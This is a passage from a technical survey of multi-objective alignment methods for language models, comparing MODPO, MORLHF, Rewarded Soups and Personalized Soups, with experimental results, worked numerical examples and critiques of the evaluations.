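For a controlled comparison, two public reward models relabelled all the pairs and later graded the trained models. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's and consistently better than those of DPO soups and DPO loss weighting. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while MORLHF was slightly ahead on harmlessness. The researchers attribute MORLHF's lead to refusals, which make a model harmless and are easy to find with reinforcement learning. MODPO's advantage was larger with a stronger KL penalty (β = 0.5), though its models also moved a little further from the reference model. With the original human labels, and with GPT-3.5 judging helpfulness and GPT-4 judging harmlessness, MODPO again had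 the better front.

The other task was the long-form question answering that Wu and colleagues had used for Fine-Grained RLHF. The preference comparisons covered overall quality, and the margin came from Wu and colleagues' reward model for relevance, factuality or completeness. At four settings for each of these three combinations, MODPO consistently beat MORLHF while moving a similar distance from the reference model. The gap was widest for relevance and factuality, the two objectives with stepwise rewards. Best-of-*n* scored far higher than both, but it selected its answers using the same reward models that were used to score them. The MODPO models had a smaller advantage of the same kind, since those reward models also supplied their margins. When the preference weight on factuality or completeness was high, some models learned to copy passages from the source, as one of Wu and colleagues'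 policies had.

A smaller experiment with three objectives also favoured MODPO. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no more than three objectives, relied on automatic judges instead of people, and assumed that a weighted sum can express what users want. They also did not test multi-turn conversations or mathematical reasoning.

Other groups have confirmed parts of these results. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), MODPO slightly outperformed a method that blends the predictions of single-objective experts when both were tested on BeaverTails. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the GAPO team) found the reverse, but agreed that MODPO generally beats DPO soups and DPO loss weighting. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, repeated the safety experiment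 and found the same steady trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness as the preference weight changed.

Tsoi and Dönmez also tested whether a few MODPO models could serve users whose preference weights fall between those used in training. They trained models at preference weights 0.2 apart, then compared two shortcuts with models trained directly at the halfway points. Using the nearest existing model gave scores that differed from the direct model's by an average of 1.06 for helpfulness and 2.32 for harmlessness. Merging the two neighbouring models gave average differences of 1.11 and 1.18. Merging was closer overall, but the merged model was well short on helpfulness at a preference weight of 0.9, so someone who needs an exact trade-off still needs a separate training run.

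### Where the equivalence breaks down

The proof that MODPO and MORLHF share an optimum assumes correct reward models for the other objectives, raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a policy flexible enough to represent the optimum, and enough comparisons to determine the reward of every response. In practice, none of these conditions is fully met, and the two methods then fail in different ways.

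Coverage is the most serious problem. In the previous section's three-response example, the middling answer was best for a user with equal preference weights. If the dataset compares only thorough answers with brief ones, the MODPO loss depends only on the odds between those two, so any probability for the middling answer fits the data equally well. PPO would generate some middling answers and, because they have the highest weighted total, make them more common. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes the general point that DPO cannot directly raise the probability of a good response that is missing from its comparisons.

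Missing data can also make bad responses more likely. According to *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), a DPO-trained policy may produce responses unlike any the reference model would generate, because the loss is computed only on responses in the dataset. RLHF applies the KL penalty to the responses the policy generates during training, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. PPO's advantage over DPO still depends on how accurately its reward models score new responses, and those models were also trained on a limited dataset.

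*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares RLHF and DPO under different kinds of error, for a single objective. If the language model cannot represent the ideal policy but the reward model can represent the true reward, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is inadequate, DPO can still reach the optimum and RLHF may not. With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage even when both models are adequate. When only a few features of a response determine its reward, a reward model can be learned with an error that depends mainly on the number of relevant features, whereas DPO's error grows with the total number of features.

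These results apply to MODPO only by analogy, since it combines a DPO-style loss with explicit reward models for all but one objective. Still, they suggest that MODPO's lead over MORLHF in the original experiments reflects how well each method trained on those tasks, and might not carry over to tasks where good answers are rare in the data. One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons on the model's own new answers. MO-ODPO, an online version of DPO described by Lee and colleagues, does this and also puts the preference weights in the prompt.

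### When the labels conflict

In offline data, raters often prefer one response for helpfulness and the other for safety. DPO loss weighting handles such pairs badly because it averages votes instead of rewards. Suppose 73 percent of raters find answer A more helpful than B, a reward gap of one point, but 95 percent find B safer, a gap of three. With equal preference weights and β = 1, MORLHF and MODPO reduce the odds of A over B by a factor of 2.7. DPO loss weighting fits the average vote of 39 percent for A and reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.6. If the safety gap is six points instead, MORLHF and MODPO reduce the odds by a factor of 12, but DPO loss weighting reduces them by only 1.7, because almost everyone already voted for B on safety and the larger gap barely changes the vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues identified the same weakness in pooled comparisons.

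Zhou and colleagues attribute part of MODPO's lead over DPO loss weighting to the fact that MODPO learns one objective at a time, while loss weighting learns from two noisy sets of labels at once. But MODPO still does worse when the labels for different objectives conflict. Li and colleagues found conflicting labels on 54 percent of pairs in BeaverTails. In HelpSteer, a dataset that rates responses on several qualities, the share rose from 12 percent with three objectives to 18 percent with five. When they trained models on equal-sized subsets in which 0, 30, 60 or 90 percent of the pairs conflicted, more conflict led to worse fronts for both MODPO and DPO soups. At 90 percent, DPO soups did little better than the model before preference training.

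Discarding the conflicting pairs would remove much of the information about the trade-off, so it doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues found that subsets with fewer conflicts generally produced better models, but changing the preference weights had less effect on those models' behaviour. Part of the improvement may also come from the subsets containing different responses. When one answer is preferred on both objectives, learning to imitate it is bound to help with both.

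Their solution, SIPO, adds a third answer to each conflicting pair. Single-objective DPO models jointly generate candidate answers at several preference weights, then criticise and revise them. SIPO keeps a candidate only if the models' implicit rewards are higher for it than for both original answers on every objective, then trains the models to prefer it to both originals. On BeaverTails this raised the helpfulness and harmlessness scores by 2.1 and 3.0 points on average. But the filter is imperfect. A separate reward model scored the new BeaverTails answers as much safer than the originals but 0.4 points less helpful than the more helpful originals. SIPO also brought no gain on pairs without conflicts, and the researchers did not combine it with MODPO.

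Counting how often two objectives conflict can also show whether users need to choose between them. In HelpSteer, helpfulness and correctness conflicted on only 3 percent of the pairs that Tsoi and Dönmez examined, and MODPO improved both at every preference weight they tried. Helpfulness and concision conflicted on 77 percent, and improving one made the other worse. This pattern did not hold on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. Helpfulness and truthfulness conflicted on 19 percent of pairs, yet every MODPO model became less truthful according to the reward model. Many answers had become long and repetitive, some averaging about 970 words. When the researchers blocked repetition, scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15, so much of the apparent trade-off may have come from how the models generated text or how the reward model scored it.

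Another approach adjusts the training updates rather than the data. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, which needs no reward models. RACO computes a DPO gradient for each objective and takes their weighted average, as DPO loss weighting does. It then adds a correction towards the objective that would otherwise improve least, capped according to the user's preference weights so that a low-weight objective cannot dominate. On Reddit summaries, where the better summary was also the longer one in 60 percent of pairs, RACO improved both quality and concision at unequal preference weights, while DPO loss weighting generally improved the favoured objective at the other's expense. In safety tests with preference weights of 0.5 and 0.8 on helpfulness, GPT-5.1 rated RACO's answers above those of two baselines in 47 to 77 percent of comparisons.

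Chen and colleagues describe DPO loss weighting as a MODPO baseline, but it lacks MODPO's margin, so these results do not show that RACO beats MODPO itself. They also criticise MODPO for needing separate reward models for different preference weights, although one set works for all weights. They proved that any point where RACO settles is a stationary point of the weighted DPO loss, meaning that small changes to the parameters no longer lower the loss. The correction can lead training to a better stationary point, but the loss still averages votes. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies the same correction with up to five objectives and a budget of 1,800 labels, choosing which objective to ask about for each pair of responses.

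## Rewarded Soups: averaging the parameters of single-objective models

MORLHF and MODPO both require the preference weights before training starts, and each new set of weights requires another training run. Rewarded Soups, which Rame and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets developers set the weights after training. They train one single-objective expert per reward, then create each user's model by taking a weighted average of the experts' parameters. Two objectives therefore require two training runs, however many users there are. The merged model is the same size as each expert, so running it takes no more compute than running a single expert.

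Rame and colleagues also argue that a small change in a user's preferences can require a noticeably different model, so a handful of models trained in advance may not include one that suits them. With merging, a user whose priorities change needs only new coefficients. Developers can add an objective later by training one more expert, and organisations with private data can train experts separately and share only the parameters.

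The name comes from *Model soups* (2022), which averaged several fine-tuned versions of a model and often produced a better one that took no more compute to run. Those versions were all trained on the same objective with different settings, and were usually weighted equally. Rewarded Soups averages models trained on different objectives, and the user sets the weights. The difference in objectives matters. When Rame and colleagues averaged two image-captioning models trained on the same reward, they covered only a small part of the range of trade-offs.

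### The recipe

All the experts start from the same reference model. Each then goes through ordinary RLHF with its own reward and otherwise identical settings. If θ<sub>i</sub> stands for all the parameters of expert *i*, the merged model has parameters

$$\theta_\lambda = \lambda_1 \theta_1 + \lambda_2 \theta_2 + \dots + \lambda_n \theta_n$$

where the merging coefficients λ are non-negative and sum to one. Suppose a certain parameter is 0.30 in the helpfulness expert and 0.50 in the brevity expert. With coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25, it becomes 0.35 in the merged model.

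The simplest way to choose the coefficients is to copy the user's preference weights, so that λ = *w*. Alternatively, developers can build merged models with many different coefficients, have each one answer some sample prompts, and keep the model that scores highest on the user's own reward. This validation needs no training, but the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of experts. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 settings for two experts, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Rame and colleagues therefore sample the coefficients at random instead of trying every combination.

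Low-rank adapters complicate the averaging. An adapter's two matrices, *A* and *B*, change the original model by their product, *BA*. The recipe calls for the average of the experts' changes, λ*B*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − λ)*B*<sub>2</sub>*A*<sub>2</sub>. It is easy to average the *A* matrices and the *B* matrices separately instead, which gives something else. As *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) sets out, multiplying the two averages produces

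$$\lambda^2 B_1A_1 + (1-\lambda)^2 B_2A_2 + \lambda(1-\lambda)\,(B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)$$

Averaging *A* and *B* separately at λ = 0.5 scales each expert's change to a quarter of its size instead of a half. The remaining terms multiply one expert's *A* by the other's *B*, a combination that neither training run produced. Two experts that make the same change can even cancel out. For example, if *A* and *B* are single numbers, both 1 in one expert and both −1 in the other, each expert's product is 1, but the averages of *A* and *B* are both zero.

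It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), merging the matrices separately lowered average performance by more than 10 percent. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *The Missing Coefficients*, where language models simulating users with various tastes compared the two kinds of merge. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, the simulated users preferred the correct merge for 57.5 percent of image captions, 53.0 percent of stories and 49.8 percent of radiology summaries. The two calculations give the same result when the experts share the same *A* or the same *B*.

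### Linear mode connectivity

Averaging the parameters of two good neural networks does not necessarily give a good one. For example, suppose a network has two internal units, each of which multiplies the input by its own parameter and replaces a negative result with zero. The network outputs the sum of the two units. With parameters 1 and −1, it computes the absolute value of its input, because one unit handles positive numbers and the other handles negative ones. With parameters −1 and 1, the units' roles are reversed and the output is the same. But averaging the two networks gives parameters of 0 and 0, so the resulting network always outputs zero.

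*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) studied when this kind of failure happens. Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of an image-recognition network on the same data in different random orders, then tested models at evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two sets of parameters. The error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error of the two endpoints. If it is close to zero, the copies are linearly mode connected. To allow for noise, they counted copies as connected when the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

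When the copies separated at the start, with random parameters, models on the line between them did no better than guessing in all but the smallest network. The barrier disappeared once the copies shared the first 3 percent of training for ResNet-20, a small network, and the first 20 percent for the larger ResNet-50. Early training apparently settles enough of the network's internal organisation that later differences don't create a barrier between the copies.

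Pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict text, gives language-model experts a much longer shared history. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network generally had no barrier between them, and that some averages of two models slightly outperformed both. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports an exception in text, where fine-tuning one pre-trained language model can lead to a few separate regions of good solutions, depending on which strategy the model learns for the task.

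These studies measured one kind of performance at a time, usually accuracy, whereas Rewarded Soups merges experts trained on different rewards, and the merged model has to do reasonably well on all of them. Merging still worked when Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training passes for news summaries and image captions, even though longer training gives the experts more time to drift apart.

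### The two working hypotheses

Rame and colleagues state two assumptions that they tested but could not prove in general. Let *R<sub>k</sub>(θ)* be the average score on objective *k* of a model with parameters θ. Their version of linear mode connectivity is that, for every objective *k* and every choice of coefficients,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

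Under this hypothesis, a merged model scores at least the weighted average of the experts' scores. If one expert scores 10 on helpfulness and 0 on brevity, and the other scores 0 and 10, merging them with equal weights must give at least 5 on both. This is a modest standard, because choosing one of the two experts at random for each prompt would also average 5 on both. A merged model would at least behave consistently from one prompt to the next.

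The Pareto-optimality hypothesis is much stronger: the merged models form a Pareto coverage set, meaning that for every combination of scores on the Pareto front, some choice of coefficients gives a merged model with those scores. In the example, suppose the equal merge scores 6 and 6 but MORLHF can produce a model that scores 8 and 8. Connectivity still holds, since 6 is more than 5, but if no other merge reaches 8 and 8, Pareto optimality fails because a user with equal preference weights misses a better model.

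Because the true front is unknown, Rame and colleagues used models trained on the weighted reward as a substitute. Matching those models supports the hypothesis only to the extent that they are close to the front.

### What the lemma proves

Rame and colleagues proved that if the Pareto-optimality hypothesis holds and a user's satisfaction is a weighted sum of the rewards, then some merged model is the best possible one for that user. Their proof starts from a model with the highest weighted total, which lies on the Pareto front for the reason given earlier for MORLHF. The hypothesis implies that some merged model has the same scores, and therefore the same total.

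The lemma depends almost entirely on its hypothesis and gives no independent reason to think that merged models reach the front. It also doesn't apply to a user whose wishes don't fit a weighted sum. As Shen and colleagues point out, it shows only that suitable coefficients exist, not that they equal the user's preference weights.

A simplified case shows why copying the preference weights as merging coefficients can go wrong. Rame and colleagues assume that each reward peaks at its own expert and falls with the square of the distance from it. Rewards can differ in curvature, or how steeply they fall, so the best coefficient for each expert is proportional to the preference weight multiplied by the curvature. Suppose there is a single parameter, with expert 1 at 0 and expert 2 at 1, and the second reward falls four times as steeply as the first. The table shows how far each merge falls below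 the experts' own scores for a user with equal preference weights.

| Coefficient on expert 2 | Loss on objective 1 | Loss on objective 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expert 1 alone) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 (copied preference weight) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 (best) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 1 (expert 2 alone) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Using the preference weights as the averaging coefficients gives this user a worse model than expert 2 alone. Validation would find the better coefficient if 0.8 were among the values tested.

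In a test with two captioning rewards, Rame and colleagues found that copying the preference weights as merging coefficients and choosing the coefficients by validation both came close to the best available merge. Shen and colleagues found a much less favourable case with 21 captioning experts. They inferred preference weights from simulated users' choices and used them as merging coefficients. They then searched the individual experts, an equal merge and 20 random merges for a model with a higher total than this merge under the same preference weights. They found one in 125 of 126 cases, and it was always a single expert.

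A higher weighted total didn't necessarily mean a model that people would prefer, though. Shen and colleagues compared both approaches with an equal merge of all the experts on radiology summaries. The merge with copied coefficients had a win rate 22 to 54 percentage points higher than the model selected for its weighted total, depending on how much feedback was available. Copying may therefore be a sensible default even where it doesn't maximise the weighted total, which is the justification for using it.

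Even with the best coefficients, merging can miss the ideal compromise, because it applies the same coefficient to every parameter. That compromise might take one parameter mostly from the helpfulness expert and another mostly from the brevity expert. Rame and colleagues derived a limit on the resulting loss for two objectives. They still assumed that rewards fall with squared distance, but allowed a different curvature for each parameter. Suppose each expert scores 1 on its own objective and 0 on the other, and the user weights the objectives equally. The best merge then has a weighted total of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for either expert. If the two rewards' curvatures never differ by more than a factor of two, no model can score above 0.78, so merging is nearly optimal. If they differ by up to a factor of ten, the limit rises to 0.92, and training directly on the weighted reward may gain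 much more.

### Why averaging parameters resembles averaging predictions

Ensembling, an old and reliable technique, combines the predictions of several models. It requires running every model for each answer, whereas a merged model runs once. Rame and colleagues adapted a proof from earlier work on averaging to show that ensembling and merging give almost the same result when the experts' parameters are close together. Near the merged model, each expert's prediction is approximately the merged model's prediction plus a term proportional to the difference in parameters. These terms cancel in the weighted average of the predictions because the merged model's parameters are the weighted average of the experts' parameters. The remaining error grows with the square of the distance between the experts.

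For example, let a network's output be the square of its only parameter. Experts with parameters of 1 and 1.2 output 1 and 1.44, which average 1.22. The merged model has a parameter of 1.1 and outputs 1.21. If the parameters are 1 and 3, the outputs average 5, but the merged model outputs 4. The parameters are ten times as far apart as before, and the discrepancy is a hundred times as large.

The resemblance between merging and averaging predictions doesn't by itself make merging a good way to reach compromises, because predictions can be averaged in more than one way. In the earlier example with thorough, middling and brief answers, averaging the two experts' probabilities gives the middling answer 35 percent of the time. Averaging their logits, the scores that a network turns into probabilities, raises this to 45 percent, exactly the MORLHF optimum for equal preference weights. The two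 kinds of average barely differ when the experts are very close together, but once the experts have moved far apart, the theory can't be used to predict which average merging will resemble, or whether it will resemble either.

In the captioning experiment, ensembling performed better than merging. Rame and colleagues note that the comparison was unfair, because running two models doubled the computation needed for each caption.

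### The 2023 experiments

The main language experiments used LLaMA-7B, an early open model that the researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained low-rank adapters with PPO to write one-sentence summaries of Reuters news stories and of Reddit posts. One reward model scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. Rame and colleagues then varied the merging coefficient between the two experts and compared the resulting front with that of several models trained on weighted sums of the rewards. They did the same for image captions, using BLEU-1 and ROUGE, which automatically measure overlap with captions written by people. BLEU-1 emphasises precision, and ROUGE emphasises coverage. The table gives the hypervolumes, for which lower is better here.

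| Task | Rewarded Soups | Training on weighted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Training on weighted rewards was about 7 percent better for news, merging was about 1 percent better for Reddit, and the two tied for captions. Merging needed only two training runs in each task. These results date from 2023, and later comparisons are less favourable to merging. In *VC-Soup*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA2-7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Merging plain experts gave an average reward of 0.19, compared with 0.96 for MODPO and 1.42 for DPO loss weighting.

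The news summaries also show how the coefficient affects the text. For a story about vigilantes in Malawi, the completeness expert reported that mobs had been killing people suspected of being vampires, and that the United Nations and the US embassy had declared some areas off limits. The accuracy expert wrote only that vigilante violence had caused widespread panic and death. As the accuracy expert's share increased, the merged models generally left out more detail, which lowers the risk of an error but makes the summary less informative. Their sentences stayed grammatical, and standard measures of text quality changed gradually between the two experts' levels.

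Other language tasks included technical questions, film reviews and a general assistant. For the assistant, Rame and colleagues trained four experts, each with a different reward model, and averaged their parameters equally. The merged model balanced all four rewards. But the reward models all scored whether an answer was adequate, and differed mainly in their architecture and training. The experiment shows that merging can reconcile four measures of overall quality. It is weaker evidence that merging can balance objectives users might want to trade off, such as safety and brevity.

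Results were more mixed in a captioning test with five rewards. An equal average of five experts beat the starting model on every measure except CIDEr, which the starting model had already been trained on. Merging only two experts worked less well when one had been trained on METEOR, a measure that also gives credit for synonyms. Training on METEOR lowered the other scores, and in those cases the models trained on weighted rewards had the better Pareto front.

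The results for image generation were similar. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.2-billion-parameter image generator for two reward models of visual appeal, one based on ratings of photographs and the other on a mixture of real-life and manga images. Merging the two resulting models gave a better front than training on the weighted rewards. Adding 10 or 20 percent of the manga expert to the photograph expert even improved the score on the photograph reward. The researchers suggest that averaging evens out some of the random variation between training runs, which was also the aim of *Model soups*. But when they added a third reward for avoiding unsafe images, training on the weighted sum scored higher than merging. The unsafe-image detector was less likely to flag poor-quality pictures, so this reward conflicted with the other two.

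The researchers also trained a simulated humanoid to run. One expert received a reward for speed alone, and the other lost points for forceful movements. Merged models scored above the average of the two experts, as the connectivity hypothesis predicts, but a model trained on the average of the two rewards did slightly better than the merged models. In a task of locating objects in pictures, merging experts for small, medium and large objects with equal weights brought performance back to the starting model's level. Training on the combined reward did no better, so the task seems to have limited performance more than merging did.

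To measure the saving in training, Rame and colleagues imagined users whose preference weights were spread evenly between two rewards, and gave each user the best model available. With two experts and 11 merging coefficients, Rewarded Soups did as well for the average user as a collection of models trained on weighted rewards, which took many more than two training runs. The comparison favours merging because a small collection has few models to choose from. It is weak evidence about a single user whose preference weights are known in advance, for whom one dedicated run may still be better.

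Across these experiments, merging worked best when the rewards were similar. Rame and colleagues' explanation is that experts trained on opposed rewards move further apart, which can break the linear connection between them. In support of this, Xu and colleagues later found that experts trained on ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness data were further apart throughout the network than experts trained only on pairs where both objectives favoured the same response. This is a problem for personalisation, because users most need a choice when objectives conflict.

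One remedy is to merge models trained on more similar rewards. In the captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues trained an extra model on an equal mixture of the two rewards and merged it with each expert. This improved the front, which shows that merging the original two experts had missed some optimal trade-offs. A later method, Bone Soups, trains all its experts on mixtures of rewards, and according to *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) this brings the merged models closer to the Pareto front.

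## Personalized Soups: merging models for conflicting personal preferences

Personalized Soups, which Jang and colleagues introduced a few months after Rewarded Soups, merges expert models to serve users whose preferences conflict. The language experiments with Rewarded Soups mostly combined qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as completeness and accuracy in a summary. But one person may want an explanation simple enough for a child while another wants a specialist's level of detail, and no single response suits both. Jang and colleagues trained a separate expert for each conflicting preference. Users state their preferences, and the system merges the matching experts into one model.

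### Three dimensions and eight types of user

The experiments used three dimensions, each with two opposing preferences.

| Dimension | Preference A | Preference B |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student can easily understand the response | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
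| Style | Friendly, witty and humorous | Unfriendly |

Picking one preference from each dimension gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types of user. Each user has a preference weight of one third on three of the six objectives and zero on the others. Users can choose their preferences, but not how much each one matters.

Directly opposed preferences, such as concise and informative, always belong to different types of user, so their experts are never merged with each other. This avoids the case where merging tends to work worst. It also leaves out anyone who wants a medium-length answer, since that might require averaging those two experts. One user's preferences can still be in tension across dimensions, for example when a user wants PhD-level answers that are also concise.

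### From GPT-4's judgements to a merged model

Jang and colleagues started from Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, and took 10,000 prompts from one of its training datasets. For each preference, a larger model, Tulu-30B, generated two responses to every prompt with the preference added as an instruction. GPT-4, used in place of human raters, then chose the response that better fitted that one preference.

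Both responses were already trying to satisfy the preference, so the differences between them could be slight. Reward models trained only on these pairs made the later PPO training less robust. The researchers therefore added a neutral response and a negative one, and trained on four comparisons per prompt:

- the positive response that GPT-4 chose over the other positive one
- a positive response over the neutral one
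- a positive response over the negative one
- the neutral response over the negative one

For concision, this could mean learning to rank a short answer above an ordinary one, an ordinary answer above a rambling one, and two short answers against each other.

PPO then trained six experts, each a low-rank adapter on Tulu-7B for one preference. To serve someone who wants simple, concise and friendly answers, the system averages the parameters of those three experts. The paper's formula allows unequal merging coefficients, but the experiments only switched preferences on or off. In the code that Jang and colleagues released, the text generation command lists three experts and no coefficients, which suggests equal weighting. The command also puts all three preferences in the prompt, so the merged model receives them through both its parameters and its instructions.

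An exact, equally weighted average of three adapters reduces each expert's changes to Tulu-7B to a third of their original size, and with ten dimensions they would shrink to a tenth. The instructions in the prompt may make up for some of this loss, but the experiments did not go beyond three dimensions and so may not reveal the problem.

### Prompted-MORL and the simpler baselines

The main alternative to Personalized Soups, Prompted-MORL, trains one model for all eight types of user. Each training prompt ends with a combination of three preferences. After the policy responds, the reward model scores the response once for each preference, and PPO trains the policy on the average score. Unlike the experts in Personalized Soups, the policy is therefore trained to balance the preferences within a single response.

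A single reward model that takes the preference as part of its input worked better here than separate reward models. Jang and colleagues suspect this is because the separate models' scores were hard to put on a common scale. The same problem can let one reward dominate the others in MORLHF.

They compared both methods with four simpler baselines:

- Unmodified Tulu-7B received no preferences at all.
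- Ordinary RLHF trained on GPT-4's judgements of which response was better in general.
- Preference prompting gave Tulu-7B the three preferences as instructions, without further training.
- Multitask training taught Tulu-7B to imitate the responses that GPT-4 had chosen for all six preferences. Tulu-30B had written these responses, so this baseline also learned from a larger model. (The paper sometimes labels it "RS", which here refers to rejection sampling, not Rewarded Soups.)

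### What GPT-4 and the crowdworkers preferred

The test used 50 open-ended questions from an existing evaluation set, which the researchers edited to remove any stated preferences. For each type of user, a judge compared two methods' answers separately on expertise, informativeness and style. A method scored +1 for each dimension it won and −1 for each it lost, and a positive total counted as a win. The win rate is the share of comparisons a method won, excluding ties.

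This scoring does not account for the size of each difference. If a user wants simple, friendly and brief answers, an answer that is slightly simpler and friendlier than its rival but far too long still wins by two dimensions to one.

GPT-4 made 400 such comparisons for each pair of methods, and 24 crowdworkers made 240. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five.

| Method | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers |
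|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Tulu-7B | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Preference prompting | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Multitask training | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |

GPT-4 ranked Personalized Soups first, while the crowdworkers ranked Prompted-MORL first. In direct comparisons between the two methods, Personalized Soups had a win rate of 53.0 percent when GPT-4 judged, and Prompted-MORL had a win rate of 56.2 percent when the crowdworkers judged.

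Neither lead is large enough to show which method is better. The crowdworkers gave Prompted-MORL 86 wins, 67 losses and 87 ties. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in seven, and one at least as wide as GPT-4's about three times in ten. Both estimates treat the comparisons as independent, but the same questions recur for every type of user, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

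The disagreement comes mostly from the two types of user who want expert-level, concise answers. For them, GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups by 45 wins to 29, while the crowdworkers preferred Prompted-MORL by 24 to 14. For the other six types, both judges favoured the same method. The crowdworkers may not be the more reliable judges here, because a non-specialist cannot easily tell whether only a PhD student could follow an answer. But GPT-4 also supplied the training labels, so the trained models had learned to produce answers it preferred. This may inflate their lead over the untrained baselines, but it does not obviously explain why the judges disagreed, because both methods were trained on GPT-4's labels.

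The human evaluation results are also inconsistent. In the main results, multitask training has a win rate of 43.5 percent against Prompted-MORL, but the counts in Jang and colleagues' appendix are 93 wins and 94 losses, or 49.7 percent. Several other pairs differ too. Averages recalculated from the counts are 57.5 percent for multitask training, 57.2 percent for Prompted-MORL and 54.2 percent for Personalized Soups. The paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning beats imitation is therefore less secure than its main table suggests, although Personalized Soups beats multitask training directly, with a 54.5 percent win rate in both sets of figures.

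Another weakness is that the researchers kept the version of each policy from its training run that had the highest average reward on the 50 test questions, so the results may overstate how well the methods trained with PPO perform.

Personalisation also reduced general helpfulness relative to ordinary RLHF, which did best when GPT-4 judged how helpful answers were without regard to the user's preferences. Personalized Soups, Prompted-MORL and multitask training stayed close to unmodified Tulu-7B, and preference prompting fell well below it. That last result comes from a small 2023 model, so it is weak evidence of how well current models follow such instructions.

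### Adding a preference later

People's preferences change, and developers can't list them all in advance. Jang and colleagues therefore tested adding two styles, sassy and sarcastic, to the original two, which raised the number of user types to 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. They retrained Prompted-MORL on all 16, but for Personalized Soups they trained only two new experts and kept the other six unchanged.

GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups in this test, with a win rate of 59.1 percent. The size of the lead is uncertain because no crowdworkers took part, and they had reversed GPT-4's order in the main comparison. Merging would still have a practical advantage if the two methods tied, because developers could add a style without retraining everything else.

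Some of the merged models' answers have faults that the win rates don't show. One test question asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb. The simple, concise and sassy model got the tone right, with a "Duh!", but answered that a banana is not a fruit. The simple, informative and sassy model invented a story about ancient Greeks and Romans who sent love messages in bananas. The expert, concise and sassy model produced a paragraph of botany with no sass. The researchers printed no answers from Prompted-MORL for comparison, so these faults may come from the small base model instead of the merging.

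Personalized Soups needs separate training data, a reward signal and a PPO run for each new preference. Until then, the system can only include the preference as an instruction in the prompt. For this reason, *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes Personalized Soups among the methods that do not generalise to new preferences. Personalized Soups can still serve new combinations of preferences if it has an expert for each one.

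### Exponential or linear cost

Jang and colleagues argue that the compute needed for Prompted-MORL grows as 2<sup>n</sup> and that for Personalized Soups only as *n*, where *n* is the total number of preferences and each dimension has two. This definition doesn't fit their experiment, where six preferences would give 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 types of user, but there were eight, or 2<sup>3</sup>. The formula gives the right count only if *n* is the number of dimensions. There are then 2<sup>n</sup> types of user and 2*n* experts, so ten dimensions would give 1,024 types and need only 20 experts.

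When developers add options to an existing dimension, the numbers of user types and experts both grow linearly. In the test with sassy and sarcastic answers, each new style added four user types and one expert. The gap between the two numbers grows exponentially only when developers add new dimensions, and this test included none.

The argument is also based on the number of user types rather than on computing time. Prompted-MORL needs one training run, though possibly a long one, while Personalized Soups needed six to cover the original preferences. Prompted-MORL's computing time grows exponentially only if the model has to see every combination of preferences during training, and the experiments did not test whether it does.

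Later evidence suggests that a prompted model can handle new combinations of preferences after training on only a sample of them. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Janus on about 197,000 system messages, which are instructions that precede a user's request. Each message described a different mixture of preferences, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a matching response. They tested Janus on 921 prompts with system messages that were not in its training data. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of Mistral 7B Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, in 75.2 percent of comparisons. The study did not compare Janus with merged models.

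### How closely the simulated users resemble people

The experiments represented each user as a combination of written preferences, and crowdworkers judged answers against those preferences instead of their own. The abstract was unchanged when Jang and colleagues presented the work at a 2024 NeurIPS workshop, and it didn't mention any tests with users' own preferences.

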